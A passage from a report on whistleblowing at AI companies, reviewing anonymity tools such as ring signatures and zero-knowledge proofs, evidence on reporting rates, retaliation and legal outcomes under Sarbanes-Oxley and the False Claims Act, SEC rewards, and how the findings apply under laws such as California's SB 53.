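Psst's safe, which relies on lawyers to do the matching, is the only one of these tools with a public record of helping whistleblowers. ZK Email's code is public and its developers call it ready for production, but they built it mainly for cryptocurrency and identity checks. The Harvard lab offers a live demo of its email code, but its network check and the Rendezvous Protocol are prototypes. Fischietto, another prototype, is a whistleblowing tool that also uses Google's sign-in tokens. According to Fischietto's *How It Works*, its proof reveals only the company's domain and a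 hash of the report. Randomised inspections are still at the research stage.

Ring signatures are a mature technology that some cryptocurrencies depend on, but no AI company is known to publish signing keys for its staff. An industry body or a union could run a directory of keys without the employer's help. Having a key would look suspicious unless enough people joined the directory for ordinary reasons, such as signing code or voting.

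Errors in new software are a more immediate danger than weaknesses in the mathematics. Aztec, the company that published Lisa A.'s post, wrote in October 2026 that its AI auditing system had found critical flaws in its network that months of expert human review had missed. Aztec also warned that a quantum computer might one day forge proofs like the ones its network uses. Such a computer would let outsiders pose as insiders, but it would not reveal who had made an old ring signature, because the signature's anonymity doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

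The recipient also has to know how to use these tools. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed cases where technical or practical mistakes had exposed whistleblowers, and found that whistleblowers often depend on other people's motives and abilities. A newsroom that can't check a zero-knowledge proof will probably ask for evidence that identifies the source instead, such as a photograph of their employee badge.

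## How well have whistleblower protections worked in practice?

Laws written for AI whistleblowers are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from corporate fraud and government contracting. That evidence covers whether people who see a problem report it, whether anyone fixes it, and whether the person who reported it keeps a job and a career. One of these can go well while another goes badly. For example, an engineer might get a dangerous model withdrawn but never work in the industry again, or she might keep her job because managers ignored her report.

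### How often people report

In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of the witnesses who did not report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, which is about one in six of all witnesses. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and their own views of what counts as wrongdoing, which may include minor matters.

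BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* describes a survey of over 1,000 workers in which a third said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. A law firm that represents employees commissioned the survey, and people may not act as they predict.

Reporting seems to be less common when the stakes are high. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined how large American frauds came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed only 17% of them, even though, according to the paper, few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Most of those who knew apparently told nobody outside the company. The study can't count frauds that employees prevented by speaking privately to a manager.

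### Anonymous reports and what companies do with them

The largest collection of hotline data comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline software and publishes yearly figures from its clients. In recent years, those clients have typically confirmed somewhat more than a third of anonymous reports and nearly half of those from people who gave their names.

Anonymous reports may be confirmed less often because investigators can't easily ask follow-up questions, or because people choose anonymity for concerns that are harder to prove. An unconfirmed report may still be true, so the gap does not show that anonymous reporters lie more often. The client companies decide for themselves whether a report is confirmed, and many reports are about personnel matters such as a rude manager, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a complaint about a safety test would fare.

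Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used more than a million NAVEX records to study whether internal reports do any good. Companies whose staff used the hotline more (by one standard deviation, a typical difference) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. The study's main weakness is that well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the reports themselves may not explain the difference.

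Court records give a much bleaker picture. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. According to the employees who sued, most companies had ignored the problem, 10% had tried to cover it up, and only 6% had opened an internal investigation. But employees had much less reason to sue if their company fixed the problem, so the sample leaves out most cases in which internal reporting worked.

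### What happens to people who report

Estimates of retaliation range from about a fifth of reporters to more than four fifths, mainly because the studies cover different people.

| Source | People studied | Share who suffered retaliation | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 ethics survey (CFA Institute) | Workers who reported any wrongdoing | 22% | Workers judged for themselves what counted |
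| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% | Famous cases are unusual |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who filed False Claims Act lawsuits | 79% | The figures come from the employees' own complaints |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Very small sample |

Dyck and colleagues found 27 frauds that employees had exposed. In ten of them, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 employees who were identified, 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In a 2007 draft of the study, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), the researchers wrote only that the employees "alleged" these outcomes. Five of the 17 cases also involved a claim of wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the company had fired these employees for raising the problem internally or the employees had exposed it in revenge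 for being fired.

The 82% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for an employee who raises an ordinary concern, and is more relevant to someone whose name becomes attached to a scandal. Even those cases may understate the consequences of speaking up, as Dyck and colleagues point out, because people who expected the worst probably stayed silent.

Some whistleblowers who lose their jobs rebuild their careers. Dey and colleagues traced 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found that they took about a year, on average, to find new work. For 52%, the next job was at least as good as the old one, while 10% took a worse job and 21% became self-employed. Thirty-five percent changed industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile, so these figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers recover.

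For a larger group of up to 1,168 people, the researchers used public records to compare each whistleblower with a colleague of the same sex and a similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was about 7% to 9% lower over the following ten years, or up to $6,500 a year. But the researchers estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss.

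### How retaliation claims fare

Employees who suffer retaliation can often bring a legal claim, but few win a ruling from the Labor Department. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which now protects Anthropic's staff when they report shareholder fraud, has the longest relevant record. The department's workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates complaints under it. As of May 2026, the latest figures by law on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page covered the year to September 2023.

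| Outcome under Sarbanes-Oxley | Fiscal years 2018–2023 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency found for the employee | 9 (1%) | 2 (2%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 17 (15%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 73 (64%) |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 89 (11%) | 12 (11%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 10 (9%) |
| Total | 803 | 114 |

About one employee in five got either a favourable finding or a settlement. The published figures don't include settlement terms, so they don't show how many people got their jobs back. They also leave out the outcomes of cases that moved to federal court, which may have included some of the strongest claims.

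The record was no better in the law's early years. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained data showing that the agency upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211 between 2002 and May 2011.

Investigations were often poor, so the many dismissals are not good evidence that most complaints were weak. The department's inspector general reviewed whistleblower investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws over a year ending in October 2009. About 80% of them failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency's data somewhat overstated how often whistleblowers got a favourable outcome.

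Many claims also fail before anyone decides whether the employer retaliated. Richard Moberly, a law professor who studied early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, told a House subcommittee that Labor Department judges had found that over 95% of cases failed at least one legal condition (quoted in Fulcrum Inquiry, 2008). These conditions included working for a covered company, reporting a covered kind of misconduct to a permitted recipient, and filing on time. Congress has since loosened some of them, so the rate may be lower today.

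Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the agency's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose to 3,352. That raised the number of new cases per staff member from 22 to about 29. The administration has proposed moving 38 of the 114 to a new office that would handle every whistleblower law except the workplace safety act. Complaints under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also go to the Department of Labor, so staff shortages there would affect AI employees too.

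### Whether rewards bring better cases

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million. In the year to September 2026, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). It had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, and the total is now above $2.4 billion.

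A few very large awards account for much of the money. In fiscal 2024, two people shared about $98 million of the $255 million that the SEC awarded. Most people who send a tip get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent 12,000. Excluding those 12,000, the SEC received roughly 300 tips for each of the 48 people it rewarded that year, and it refused awards to 275 people. Awards usually come years after the tip, so the people rewarded in a given year are mostly not the people who sent tips that year, and these numbers show only that a payment is unlikely.

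Future awards depend on how many cases the SEC brings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money involved fell to about $1.1 billion. The agency's staff had already shrunk by 18% since 2024, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether rewards attract false claims, as critics expect, by comparing healthcare with other industries. The government is a major customer in healthcare, so the False Claims Act often offers a reward there. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Frivolous suits, defined as those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, were less common in healthcare. The comparison still held after the researchers allowed for regulation and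 the number of management layers in each industry, but healthcare may differ in other ways.

Dey and colleagues had a better test, because three appeals court decisions made whistleblowing more profitable in some parts of the United States and not in others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, joined about 3% more of them, and about 3% more ended in a settlement. The longer investigations could just mean that officials had more work, but the shares of cases that the department joined and that companies settled should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless. The researchers also found no drop in the share of people who told their company before suing.

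These results support paying for information about fraud. Someone who files a False Claims Act suit usually needs a lawyer willing to take the case, which filters out many bad claims. An online form has no such filter, so a few people can submit thousands of tips, as the two who sent the SEC 12,000 did. An authority with only a few AI experts would have more trouble handling that many tips than the SEC does.

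The main argument for paying AI insiders is fairness. Moberly told Congress in *Testimony of Richard E. Moberly* (2007) that the whistleblower bears most of the harm from a disclosure, while the benefits go almost entirely to other people. Dey and colleagues estimate an expected reward of about $140,000 under the False Claims Act, enough to cover more than 20 years of the average income loss they found.

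The same formula would work badly for AI safety because it pays whistleblowers a share of a penalty, and many dangerous decisions break no law and so lead to no penalty. California's maximum fine for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is $1 million per violation, which would not meet the SEC's threshold. If a state scheme paid 30% of that fine, the whistleblower would get $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI.

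Rewards can also be slow. In three of the healthcare and contracting suits that Dyck and colleagues studied, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such suits took five to ten years. A person who has just lost a salary and perhaps a visa needs money much sooner. Companies worry that a reward encourages staff to wait while the damage grows. The SEC tries to prevent this by reducing awards for people who delay, as it did in eight cases in fiscal 2025.

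### Europe and the new AI channels

Evidence on the EU Whistleblower Directive mostly covers whether governments passed the required laws. Most member states missed the December 2021 deadline, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late. A 2024 European Commission review compared national laws with the directive and found gaps, including in the protection against retaliation. It did not measure how often whistleblowers kept their jobs.

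Statistics collected under the directive won't help answer that question either, because member states are supposed to send the Commission yearly figures, where available, on reports, investigations and money recovered, but not on what happened to the people who reported.

There is even less evidence about channels that deal with AI. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool still has no public track record, and Psst's figures cover the whole technology industry. As of early December 2026, no retaliation claim under SB 53's new provisions appears to have become public.

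California's first figures are due from January 2027, when SB 53 begins requiring the attorney general to publish anonymised annual totals of employees' reports. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had few serious problems, that they fixed them internally, or that staff did not trust the attorney general's office. The internal reports that large developers must show their directors every quarter would help show which explanation is right, but the companies don't have to publish them.

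### What carries over to AI companies

Whistleblowers at AI companies will probably also lose claims because they don't meet legal definitions, since SB 53's conditions are in some ways narrower than those of Sarbanes-Oxley. Those identified in a major scandal will probably also face a high rate of retaliation, because an AI company with a large release or a stock market listing at stake has as much to lose as the companies studied.

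Anonymity is likely to work less well at AI companies. More than a third of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study hid their names, but they exposed frauds at large companies, where many people might have known about the fraud. At an AI company, perhaps six people understand a particular test. The hotline figures have the same limit, because they come mostly from large workforces and common kinds of complaint.

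The financial studies probably understate what a senior AI researcher could lose. An expected reward of $140,000 is about three years' pay for an ordinary employee but only 7% of a $2 million shareholding. Shares may also discourage staff from reporting by giving them a reason to protect the company's value. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees with larger stock options behaved differently, but that group began at an average of $6,699 per employee, so the result can't show how people with millions at stake would behave.

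It is unclear how whistleblowing would affect an AI researcher's later career. AI researchers are in demand, and some could move to a university, a government institute or an outside evaluator. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a specialist whom they all refuse to hire loses access to the systems she knows how to test. A report could also put a spouse's income at risk, because SB 53 does not protect family members from retaliation and, according to LawAI, spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

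The older evidence is least useful for judging whether a warning would arrive in time. Most of the successes in these studies involved stolen money, which a court can order a company to repay years later. But an AI company may release a model a few weeks after a failed test, and if it publishes the weights, no later settlement can take them back.
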